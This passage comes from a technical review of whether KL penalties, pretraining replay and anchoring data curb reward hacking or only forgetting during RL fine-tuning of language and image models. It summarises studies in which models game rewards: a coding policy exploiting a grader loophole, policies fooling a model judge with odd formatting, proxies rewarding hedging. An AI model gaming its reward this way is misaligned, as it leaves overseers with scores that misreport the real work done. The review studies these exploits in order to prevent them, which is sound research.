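| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

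GRPO caused almost no forgetting in five of the six cases, and it learned Countdown far better than supervised training did.

The KL penalty explains little of this. Lowering β from 0.05 to zero hardly changed the balance between gain and drop, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model on IFEval is also the only case in the table where GRPO caused noticeable forgetting, so the penalty may matter for retention only when training causes forgetting.

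### Learning from the model's own answers

The researchers instead credit on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just written. They illustrate this with a simple simulation in which the policy is a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training stretches the curve to cover outside examples and takes some probability away from the old hump. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts the hump that is already closer to the new task. When both methods had learned the new task equally well, supervised training had lost 12% of the overlap with the old knowledge, while reinforcement learning had left it largely intact.

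The result depends on the starting policy. When that policy's distribution had only one peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training. When it had two peaks, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting if the new target was far from anything the policy already did. Learning a strange exploit may be a similar case, and if so, gaming the reward would cause forgetting.

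Experiments with real models support the idea that on-policy data reduces forgetting. A model trained on its own correct answers still forgot a lot when it generated them all before training, but it forgot little or nothing when it generated new ones at the start of each epoch.

This could be a problem for the OpenLLaMA replay experiment, which trained on a fixed set of saved responses. But the effect may have been small, because those responses came from successive versions of the model during training. In *Retaining by Doing*, models that imitated answers saved from a GRPO run forgot only slightly more than the GRPO models.

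InstructGPT forgot much more, even though it also learned from its own responses. Training length probably isn't the main reason, since InstructGPT used 256,000 responses, about twice as many as GRPO training on IFEval. The GRPO run used about 13,000 prompts, with five responses to each prompt in each of two epochs, or about 130,000 responses.

A more likely reason is the difference in reward. A program that checks answers gives no extra reward for changing an answer that is already correct, whereas a reward model can keep rewarding changes of style. The newer study also started from finished chat models, so its measurements don't include any forgetting that happened in earlier training.

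The study also found a weaker link between forgetting and KL distance from the starting model than Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal did. Across all its models, tasks and training methods, the correlation was 0.52, so distance explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in their work.

Individual runs could differ a lot. The small Llama model moved a KL distance of 70.6 when trained on Countdown with GRPO, and its other scores improved slightly. The small Qwen model moved only 3.0 when trained on MMLU with its own saved answers, but its other scores fell by 14 points. Distances on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but these results are another reason not to substitute KL distance for skill tests.

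*Retaining by Doing* didn't measure reward gaming. Its rewards are harder to exploit than a learned reward, but a policy could still, for example, meet a word limit with useless text. The paper did test general conversation on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with GPT-4's. After GRPO training on IFEval, the larger Llama model's win rate rose from 41.6% to 43.1%, and the larger Qwen model's fell from 36.5% to 35.2%. Neither policy became much worse at ordinary conversation, but these results don't show how the policies met the instructions they were trained on.

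### Finding a setting where replay has something to preserve

An experimenter can't learn much about replay from a run that forgets almost nothing. The worst case for GRPO in the table is the Llama model trained on IFEval, which drops 3.4 points. If replay recovered 80% of that drop, the gain would be 2.7 points. On a single test the size of the study's MMLU set, with 2,042 questions and scores near 70%, the 95% interval for the difference between two policies is about ±2.8 points. Combining several tests would narrow the interval, but replay's effect could still be hard to detect.

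Such a setting can be useful without replay, though. If a policy trained without a KL penalty keeps all its measured skills and still games the reward, losing those skills can't be the cause. If adding the penalty reduces the gaming, it must do so in some way other than preserving those skills. The experimenter needs only two arms, with and without the penalty, and a reward with known flaws, such as incomplete program tests. The result might not apply to training on a learned reward, where forgetting and gaming can affect each other.

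With a learned reward, it makes sense to train the arm with neither replay nor a KL penalty and measure its skills before running the arms with replay. If the skill loss is small compared with the noise, the experimenter can choose a different model or harder skill tests.

OpenLLaMA-3B is a reasonable candidate because it forgets under RLHF and its pretraining data is public, but it is hard to train with PPO when β is zero. The researchers found that LoRA avoided some of the instability, so it may allow a stable run without the penalty. All four arms would then have to use LoRA, and the experimenter would have to check that the model still forgets enough for replay to matter.

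## Studies of gaming: when KL penalties reduce it

KL penalties usually reduce gaming when policies train for the same number of steps. It is much less clear whether they discourage exploits more than useful learning. An influential 2022 experiment found that the penalty did no more than early stopping would have. Some later experiments found a larger benefit, mainly where the reward was easy to exploit, but they usually also found another method that worked better. None of these experiments appears to include pretraining replay, so they test only the penalty's effect on gaming.

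### Three meanings of "reduces gaming"

The claim that a penalty reduces gaming can mean three things, depending on which policies we compare.

The penalized policy games the reward less than an unpenalized policy trained for the same number of steps, but a penalty that merely slowed all learning would produce the same result.

The penalized policy games the reward less than an unpenalized policy at the same KL distance from the starting model. This would mean that the penalty changes the direction in which the policy moves, as well as how far it goes.

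The penalized policy games the reward less than an unpenalized policy that does the real task equally well. For example, both policies might find the right date in 80% of passages, while the penalized one hedges half as often. This kind of reduction comes closest to selective suppression, and it matters most to a developer who wants the benefits of reinforcement learning without the exploits.

### The gold-reward method

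Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of human raters, because human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of dozens of training runs. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses from a fine-tuned GPT-3 policy, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies, each against a single proxy, and plotted the gold and proxy scores against each policy's KL distance from its starting point.

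One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" For this prompt, the researchers used the simpler method of sampling many responses and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

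For reinforcement learning, the average gold score followed

R(d) = d ( a − b log d )

where d is the square root of the KL distance, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score rises at first, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so their peaks were higher and came later.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though the gold score would rise by less. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

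### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs. To test its effect, they varied its coefficient, β, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold scores from all these runs fell on the same curve, and a larger β only made the policy settle at a shorter distance along it.

A rough calculation shows why a penalty can act this way. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, so it is about c × d. The penalty is β × d², because d² is the KL distance. The proxy score minus the penalty is largest at d = c/(2β), so doubling β halves the d at which training settles. Without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a developer could reach the same d by stopping at the right step. Either way, the developer has to guess where the gold score would peak, because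 real training has no gold score to check.

The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, which follows from how the penalized objective is defined. The best policy under a KL penalty must have the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL distance, because another policy with more proxy reward at the same distance would have a better total. An unpenalized policy can use some of its distance on changes that don't affect the proxy reward. In this experiment, the penalized policies gained more proxy reward for the same distance, but the extra proxy reward did not raise the gold score.

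These results are a serious problem for the idea that the penalty selectively suppresses gaming. They support the claim that it reduces gaming at equal steps, provided that training runs past the peak in gold score. At equal KL distance, the penalty gave no measurable benefit in gold score, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger, which indicates more gaming. The penalty did no better at equal gold score. While the gold score is still rising, two policies with the same gold score are at the same distance, so the penalized one has the larger gap.

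If this result held generally, a developer could use replay to preserve skills, drop the penalty and stop training early. The penalty would still be a convenient way to stop, but it would affect useful learning in the same way as exploits.

### How far the early-stopping result applies

Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and their result on the KL penalty may depend on those settings. Their runs without the penalty were still restrained, because PPO itself limits updates. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they didn't know why.

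The gold model is also a simplified substitute for human raters. Its labels are always consistent, unlike those of InstructGPT's contractors, and it belongs to the same model family as the proxies, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The study doesn't cover cases where the labels differ from what people want.

Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned against extrapolating to more capable ones. That warning matters more now that developers train far stronger policies on graders that run code. The finding is good evidence about PPO-trained chat models with about a billion parameters, but much weaker evidence about how a KL penalty affects a coding agent.

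### Distance from the wrong thing

If proxies fail on unfamiliar responses, it would make sense to keep the policy near the reward model's training data. A KL penalty keeps it near the starting model instead. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches with the gold-reward method. Their gold model was based on Llama 3 8B, their proxies had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and their policy was Alpaca-7B, an early chat model.

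Each proxy was trained both to score responses and to predict the next token of the text in its own training data. Its token predictions identify tokens in a response that would be out of place in that data. On pairs of responses without such tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time. On pairs with them, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. During ordinary training, these unfamiliar tokens became much more common as overoptimization set in.

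Dai and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible value to unfamiliar tokens and leaves the values of familiar ones unchanged. The policy can then move far from its starting point as long as it writes the kinds of text the proxy was trained on. In a comparison with KL penalties of several strengths, the penalized policies began to overoptimize at shorter KL distances, while the new method avoided overoptimization even at longer ones.

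The KL penalty does worse in this comparison at equal KL distance. Policies at the same distance can game the reward a lot or very little, depending on what has changed in their behavior. The penalty discourages useful new behaviors and exploits alike if the starting model rarely showed either.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They accept that token-by-token KL penalties can greatly reduce reward hacking, but argue that these penalties restrict the policy too much. They prefer to penalize responses that look like outliers in the reward model's internal representation.

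*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that in image generation, penalizing only about a tenth of the samples is enough to prevent hacking. The method penalizes samples that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. If the same were true of language models, most of an ordinary KL penalty would restrain the policy on samples with no exploit to suppress.

All three papers propose a replacement for the ordinary KL penalty, so their authors had more reason to tune the new method than the old one. Their evidence that reward models fail on unfamiliar text is more convincing than their comparisons between methods, because it doesn't depend on how well they tuned the penalty.

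### More than early stopping

Ackermann and colleagues provide the best evidence that the penalty can do more than early stopping does. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on chat prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences and judged the final responses against reference answers. The researchers stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, including the runs with no penalty.

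They also trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer and its format or from a small language model that was given the correct answer. The table shows win rates for chat and true accuracy for mathematics, in per cent. Its last column is for a method the researchers propose to replace the penalty.

| Task and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
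|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics, rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

On the chat task, the KL penalty added 4 to 9 points. Stopping the unpenalized runs early didn't make up the difference, which suggests that the penalty does more than stop training early. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because the researchers tuned its strength at each size, while the unpenalized runs had no such setting to tune. Some of the benefit is probably real, since it appears at all three sizes.

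The penalized policies therefore reached a quality that the unpenalized ones never did, so the benefit wasn't limited to comparisons at equal steps. This doesn't show that they gamed the reward less at equal true performance, because the researchers didn't count exploits in policies with the same win rate.

With a language model as the judge, unpenalized policies learned to exploit it with odd formatting, and the larger model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%, so the penalty still allowed substantial real improvement. But true accuracy peaked early in these runs, so an earlier checkpoint might have made the unpenalized policy look better. The smaller model's gain of 3.5 points is within the variation between seeds. The penalty also doesn't always work against judges of this kind, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM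 Post-Training* found similar hacking at every β it tried.

With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. It helped where the policy could easily fool the grader and was useless or harmful elsewhere. Selective suppression of reward exploits would produce this pattern, but so would early stopping, which helps most when a run would otherwise go past its peak.

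### Flat rewards and a moving reference

Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every row of the table. It penalizes the squared size of the reward gradient, which steers the policy away from weights where a small change would alter its reward a lot. The reasoning is that if two nearly identical responses get very different scores, the proxy is probably wrong about at least one of them. In the runs that used a model as judge, the gradient grew just as hacking began.

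Gradient regularization may not help with our example if the reward model overrates every kind of hedging. The reward could then be even across a wide range of responses, and the method would do little to steer the policy away from hedging. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour regions like this, where the reward is flat but wrong, although they didn't see it happen.

They also tested reference resets, in which the training code periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Under the reverse-KL formula, each round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so i rounds multiply them by exp(ir/β). A single round with the coefficient β/i gives the same result, so in theory resetting the reference only weakens the penalty.

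On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed value of β reached the same gold score as resets did. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well with and without resets.

If the best policies are the same in theory, the difference must come from the route training takes. The single curve that Gao and colleagues found therefore seems less likely to be a general law. The result also suggests that a policy can avoid some gaming without staying close to its starting point. Resets weaken the pull towards the original model, so keeping that model's skills is an unlikely reason for the improvement. However, Ackermann and colleagues didn't measure skills outside the task.

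### A coding grader with a loophole

The studies of chat models infer gaming from a gap between two scores, but in coding, researchers can count instances of it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that had a known loophole. A program that used the loophole earned as much reward as one that solved the problem. They counted a response as gaming if it used the loophole and its solution was wrong.

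The paper is mainly about why a habit learned under one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's request) sometimes spreads to others. It argues that a model has a default persona, which influences how it behaves under every prompt. It therefore tests a second KL penalty, applied to responses that the policy writes with no system prompt, even though the policy trains under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The table gives results under the training prompt, in per cent, with the spread between runs.

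| Training | Accuracy | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| RL without a penalty | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 49.8 ± 7.8 |
| RL with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| RL with a KL penalty under no system prompt | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |

Without a penalty, about 95% of responses were either correct or exploits, and just over half of those were exploits. The gaming rate was still 53.6% when the model was explicitly told not to hack the reward.

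The ordinary KL penalty, with β = 0.05, removed the exploits completely. This is the clearest evidence in the literature that the penalty reduces gaming at equal training steps. Zhao and colleagues argue that it did so largely by preventing useful change, because accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under all four prompts they tested. That may be right, but the evidence is weak, because the penalized policy's accuracy was 4.7 points below the unpenalized one's, which is less than the spread between unpenalized runs.

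We can't tell from this experiment whether the ordinary penalty reduces gaming at equal true performance. To find out, we would need an unpenalized checkpoint with about 41% accuracy. If that checkpoint came from before the policy found the loophole, it might not game the grader either, and early stopping would again explain the result.

The penalty under no system prompt passes this test. The policy trained with it is almost as accurate as one trained without a penalty, and it shows almost no gaming. This is also a reverse KL penalty, so reverse KL penalties can be selective if they don't act directly on the prompts where the policy is learning. Gaming stayed at or below 0.7% for coefficients from 0.01 to 1, except under a prompt that explained the loophole and encouraged the policy to use it. Larger coefficients mainly reduced accuracy.

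*Steering RL Training*, the 2025 post that introduced this coding test, sets a stricter standard by comparing each remedy with a policy trained on the same problems without the loophole. A remedy succeeds only if the resulting policy games no more than that one and performs at least as well. This seems the right comparison, because a policy that gets half its reward from a loophole may learn less about programming than it could have. The accuracy loss from the ordinary penalty could therefore be larger than 4.7 points when measured against a policy trained without the loophole.

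### How a small penalty can stop an exploit

For cases like this, where an automatic check supplies the reward, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows theoretically that staying close to the reference model limits how much the gaming rate can change. The limit applies equally to increases and decreases, so a KL penalty can also hold back a fall in gaming. The limit guarantees a low gaming rate only if the reference model rarely games and the KL distance is small.

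To raise an exploit from one response in a thousand to half of its responses, a policy must move a KL distance of at least 2.8. If the exploit starts at one in a million, the distance is at least 6.2. At β = 0.05, the penalties for these distances are only 0.14 and 0.31 points of reward, while the grader in the coding experiment gave 3 points for an exploit. The actual distances may be much larger than these minimums, but the penalty probably didn't outweigh the reward for the exploit.

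The penalty may instead have kept the policy from finding the exploit often enough to learn it. Zhao and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own version of the penalty, which they think gives reinforcement learning fewer chances to sample and reinforce the exploit. If so, a small penalty could prevent gaming in a short run but fail in a longer one, or fail against an exploit the starting model already uses occasionally.

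### Why some developers drop the penalty

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty when a rule can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, and say developers usually want to let the policy move further from its starting model. The penalty also slows training and may not improve the result, but the Kimi team kept it for stability. The GSM8K results are consistent with dropping it, since the penalty never helped when a rule supplied the reward.

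Ackermann and colleagues argue that policies can hack even an accurate rule by concentrating on easy questions. In a run without a KL penalty on harder mathematics problems, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. This is a real problem, but "gaming" doesn't quite describe it, because the extra answers on easy questions are correct and so earn true reward as well.

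When a reward rule has gaps, the effect of a KL penalty depends on how training would go without it. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, a penalty undid an improvement that training would otherwise have made. In another of their settings, which used plain gradient descent, training without a penalty got worse until every accepted answer was an exploit and true accuracy was zero. A penalty should help in such cases because it holds the policy near the starting model's mix of exploits and correct answers. A developer usually can't know in advance which way training will go, but one way to find out is a trial run without the penalty.

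*SAGE* (2026) reports another drawback of dropping the penalty. With GRPO and automatically checked rewards, training without the penalty earned more reward but did substantially worse in the final evaluation. *SAGE* interprets this as evidence that a reverse KL penalty prevents reward hacking. However, its unpenalized runs had consistently smaller gradients, whereas Ackermann and colleagues saw gradients grow when hacking began. The unpenalized policy may instead have overfit, learning a narrow set of solutions that worked in training but failed on new problems. In that case, the penalty would have helped by keeping the policy's answers varied.

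## Studies that test anchoring data against gaming

Pretraining replay works as a control only if preserving skills is the only way it affects exploits. We can check this using experiments in which researchers added a loss on fixed data to anchor the model while it learned something else, then measured gaming or other misbehaviour.

Anchoring data clearly reduced gaming in image and video generation, but the evidence from language models is weaker and mixed. Most of these studies anchored the model to good answers or to its own earlier output, and neither is a fair substitute for ordinary pretraining text.

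### "PTX" losses that use demonstrations

InstructGPT's "ptx" loss used pretraining data, but some later papers, such as *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use the same name for a loss on demonstrations, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

Demonstrations are convenient for teams that start from another developer's model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* extends, started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 public instruction-following examples. A team starting there has access to those examples but not to Meta's pretraining corpus.

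Demonstrations are a problem here because they show good responses to prompts much like those used in RLHF. Training on them makes those responses more probable and leaves less probability for all others, including exploits, even if the policy hasn't lost any skill.

In the earlier example about the bridge, giving the year earned a reward of 1 and the string of caveats earned 3. Replaying unrelated text that shared no weights with the answer left the exploit at 100%. Suppose the extra loss instead uses demonstrations that always give the year. The best policy then gives the year with probability γ/(μ − 1), by the forward-KL formula, and μ equals 3 as long as the exploit has any probability. The year therefore has probability γ/2 and the exploit has the rest, which is half at γ = 1 and zero at γ = 2.

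Demonstrations could also counter real flaws in a reward. *Safe RLHF* trains a separate cost model to score how harmful a response is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found that this model reacts more to keywords such as "dangerous" and "unethical" than to meaning. It gave an unsafe rating to a reply that told a novelist nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. It can also miss harmful replies that avoid the keywords. A policy could exploit this by learning which words to avoid. Demonstrations that use those words in harmless answers would counteract this avoidance.

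An arm trained with demonstrations therefore does not isolate the effect of retention. It could still help test whether InstructGPT's policy forgot how to be a good assistant when the KL penalty was removed, but a fall in gaming would be hard to interpret.

### Pretraining images in reinforcement learning

The study closest in form to PPO-ptx is about image generation. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the noise added to real images. The loss on this prediction, called the diffusion loss, plays the same role as next-token loss in a language model.

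Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 with a PPO-style algorithm and added the diffusion loss on caption-image pairs from pretraining data "to further prevent over-optimization of the reward function". InstructGPT's developers used the KL penalty for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues' objective has no KL penalty, so their experiment resembles our replay-only arm.

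The reward came from ImageReward, a model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons of images. On held-out prompts from real users, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.85. Another method, ReFL, which passes the reward model's gradients directly into the image model, scored 1.29. But human raters preferred the images from Zhang and colleagues' method, and ReFL's images tended to have too much detail and visible noise.

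Replay may have limited gaming here, but the study compares whole methods rather than testing replay alone. The researchers attribute ReFL's greater tendency toward reward hacking to its direct access to the reward model's gradients. Their policy also finished with a much lower proxy reward than ReFL's, and a less optimized policy would probably game less anyway. Isolating the effect of the data loss would require running the same algorithm with and without it and comparing human ratings.

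The pretraining data wasn't neutral either, because the researchers used 12 million images that an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality had scored at 6 or above. Stable Diffusion 2's images for the user prompts had an average aesthetic score of 5.78, so the data loss probably pulled the model towards more attractive images than it made before. This resembles training on demonstrations more than replaying a random sample of pretraining data.

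Replay also seems not to have preserved everything it should have. The base model tended to draw people with light skin. After it was trained on ImageReward alone, a measure of skin-tone imbalance rose from 0.57 to 0.66. When it was trained for varied skin tones instead, its ImageReward score fell from 0.27 to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues compare these side effects to the alignment tax. They reduced them by training on several rewards together, although their objective already included the data loss.

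### A data loss in place of the KL penalty

A later study makes comparisons closer to those in our experiment, but its data is less similar. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, compared three ways of training image and video models. DanceGRPO has no KL penalty, FlowGRPO has a reverse KL penalty, and the researchers' own method, DDRL, replaces the penalty with a diffusion loss on fixed data. No arm combined the penalty with the data loss.

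In the video experiments, NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 models were trained against automatic quality measures, and people then compared the videos without knowing which method had produced each one. After 256 training iterations, people preferred the base model's videos to those from DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO, even though the trained models earned higher rewards. But the DDRL model beat the base model in 32% of comparisons, lost in 16%, and tied in the rest.

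The main comparison used only 128 iterations, to limit the damage to the other methods. DDRL's videos were still preferred on balance in all eight settings, which covered two model sizes, two rewards and two kinds of prompt. In one setting, where the smaller model generated video from text, the average reward was 0.41 before training, 0.72 without a penalty, 0.41 with the KL penalty and 0.60 with the data loss. The KL penalty apparently prevented almost all learning. Training without a penalty improved the scores for motion and visual quality but made the model follow the text less closely, while the data loss improved all three.

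The gaming in that setting may have been mild, though. The base model's videos lost to DDRL's by 23 percentage points, while the unpenalized model's lost by 11, so 128 iterations without a penalty may still have improved the videos overall.

A stronger KL penalty didn't solve the problem in longer runs. With β = 0.1, the KL distance levelled off midway through training, but the videos later developed unrealistic noise textures. Ye and colleagues think this is because the penalty relies on the reference model's predictions, which are unreliable when the policy generates half-finished videos unlike anything in the reference model's training. A data loss avoids this by using real or previously generated examples. It isn't clear how far the explanation applies to language models, because a reference language model usually gives strange text a low probability.

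### Less gaming at a similar reward

The most useful result here comes from a smaller test on images. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, using a text-recognition program as the reward. The policy could game this reward by drawing large central captions on simplified backgrounds. The researchers chose checkpoints with similar final reward, to approximate a comparison at equal proxy reward. The vote margin below is the percentage of comparisons a method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

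| Training | Text accuracy (the reward) | ImageReward | Vote margin against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | 1.13 | Not reported |
| No KL penalty (DanceGRPO) | 0.846 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| KL penalty (FlowGRPO) | 0.845 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| Data loss (DDRL) | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0 |

None of these models was trained on ImageReward, so it is a rough check on the images' overall quality. The unpenalized model lost a lot of quality, the KL-penalty model lost less, and the data-loss model lost none. The KL penalty therefore seems to have reduced gaming without reducing the proxy reward, and the data loss reduced it further.

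Other image studies disagree about the KL penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the penalty mainly changed how long training took, and that models with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. In contrast, He and colleagues prevented hacking with a penalty on only a small share of samples. The penalty may not explain all of the difference between FlowGRPO and DanceGRPO in the table above, because DanceGRPO also differs in using the same starting noise for every image of a given prompt.

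The comparison also slightly favours the data loss. DDRL's final text accuracy was about two points lower, and it used a third of the learning rate, which the researchers found more stable for their method. About half of the study's 15 voters were also its authors. These factors seem too small to explain a 53-point margin over the unpenalized model, but they might explain some of the 22-point margin over the KL penalty.

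### Why the image results do not rule out replay as a control

DDRL's data differed from ordinary replay, so replay may still be a good control even if a loss on fixed data can reduce gaming more than the KL penalty does. In the video experiments, each update paired a prompt from the fine-tuning set with its high-quality video, so the data loss trained the model on a good response to that prompt. In the image test, the data came from the base model, so the loss pulled the policy back towards its earlier style. Both losses are forms of forward KL that can limit exploits directly.

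The gaming also differed from hedging in that it was itself a loss of skill. An image model that replaces a detailed street with a plain background and a large caption has stopped drawing realistic streets. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes reward hacking similarly, as shortcuts that degrade parts of image quality the reward doesn't measure. Ye and colleagues noticed that a model's outputs were mostly hacked if its diffusion loss had risen by more than 10%, which also suggests that gaming and forgetting went together.

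In image models, a loss that preserves realistic backgrounds would reduce this kind of gaming even if it only aided retention. A language model that hedges about when the bridge opened may still be able to give the date, so preserving its reading comprehension won't necessarily make it answer plainly. The retention explanation is therefore easier to defend for image models than for language models that hedge.

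Ye and colleagues also prove that their method can have the same kind of optimum as a reverse KL penalty, with probabilities proportional to the data's probabilities times exp(r/β). A plain forward KL doesn't have this optimum, so the proof first transforms the reward with the function −exp(−x). The researchers left this transformation out of their experiments to keep reward scales comparable, so the theorem doesn't explain their results, although the results are still evidence that a data loss can work.

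### A supervised loss as a guard against overoptimization

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument that training a language model on good answers directly limits overoptimization. It considers a policy trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. The method chooses the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model, which must fit the comparisons reasonably well but otherwise scores the policy as low as possible relative to some baseline responses. A response that scores highly only because of missing data then loses its advantage.

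They show that this adversarial problem reduces to a simple loss with two parts, which they call RPO. The first part is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model and has a built-in KL penalty. The second is supervised training on the baseline responses, which in their experiments were the chosen ones.

A small example shows what the supervised part does. Suppose there are three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contains only one comparison, in which someone preferred a to b. The DPO loss is minimized whenever b has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between a and c, so the policy could end up giving c, the worst response, half the time. Adding supervised training on a moves all the probability to a.

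The main theorem says that, with high probability, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any suitable comparison policy's by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. It relies on these assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their true rewards.
- The true reward is one of the reward models under consideration, and all of their scores lie between 0 and some number R.
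- A finite set of reward models can approximate all the others closely.
- The comparisons cover the comparison policy well enough that a reward model with small errors on the data can't make very large errors about that policy.

Deriving the simple loss from the adversarial problem also requires the set of reward models to be compact and to satisfy a condition similar to convexity.

The first two assumptions exclude one important kind of gaming. If contractors consistently favour hedged answers, the "true reward" in the theorem is the reward that explains their choices, including their preference for hedging. The theorem covers mistakes caused by too little data, but not bias in the labels.

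The guarantee is also loose in practice because it includes a factor of (1 + exp(R))². By a rough calculation, with R = 3, 60,000 comparisons and a coverage coefficient of 1, the bound at 95% confidence is already larger than 3, the greatest possible shortfall. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how the loss could help than for estimating how much.

In this theory, supervised training on good answers helps because it makes the policy cautious about uncertain rewards, which is suppression in our terms. Forgetting plays no part in the explanation. The argument doesn't extend to pretraining replay, because the comparisons have to cover the baseline responses, and ordinary pretraining documents aren't responses to the prompts in those comparisons.

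### What the RPO experiment measured

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other on Gemma. They added the supervised loss to DPO and left the other settings unchanged. In our terms, DPO is an arm with a KL penalty, and RPO is an arm with both a KL penalty and anchoring data. They did not test anchoring data without the penalty.

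One study of RPO treated a falling probability of the chosen responses as a sign of overoptimization, and found that this probability was notably higher with RPO. But RPO's supervised loss directly trains the model to raise that probability, so it would probably be higher whether or not RPO reduced gaming.

Judgments by GPT-4 are more informative, but they show only a small benefit. On held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for the Mistral-based model and 54% for the Gemma-based one. Each figure comes from 150 examples, giving a 95% interval of about ±8 points, so neither is clearly different from an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 for the Mistral-based model was 23.3% with RPO and 21.2% with DPO. For the Gemma-based model, the rates were 15.5% and 15.4%.

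The researchers also report that RPO improved mathematics, reasoning and coding. The supervised loss could therefore have helped by improving or preserving skills as well as by limiting overoptimization. The evidence is also limited because the policy trains on saved responses, so it never gets rewarded for an exploit that it discovers while writing its own answers.

### Mixing in alignment data

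The last study, *Selective Generalization* by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, examines how to stop bad behaviour learned in one setting from spreading to others. It is the furthest from RLHF because it has no reward to game, but it is still useful because it compares next-token training with a KL penalty on the same fixed data.

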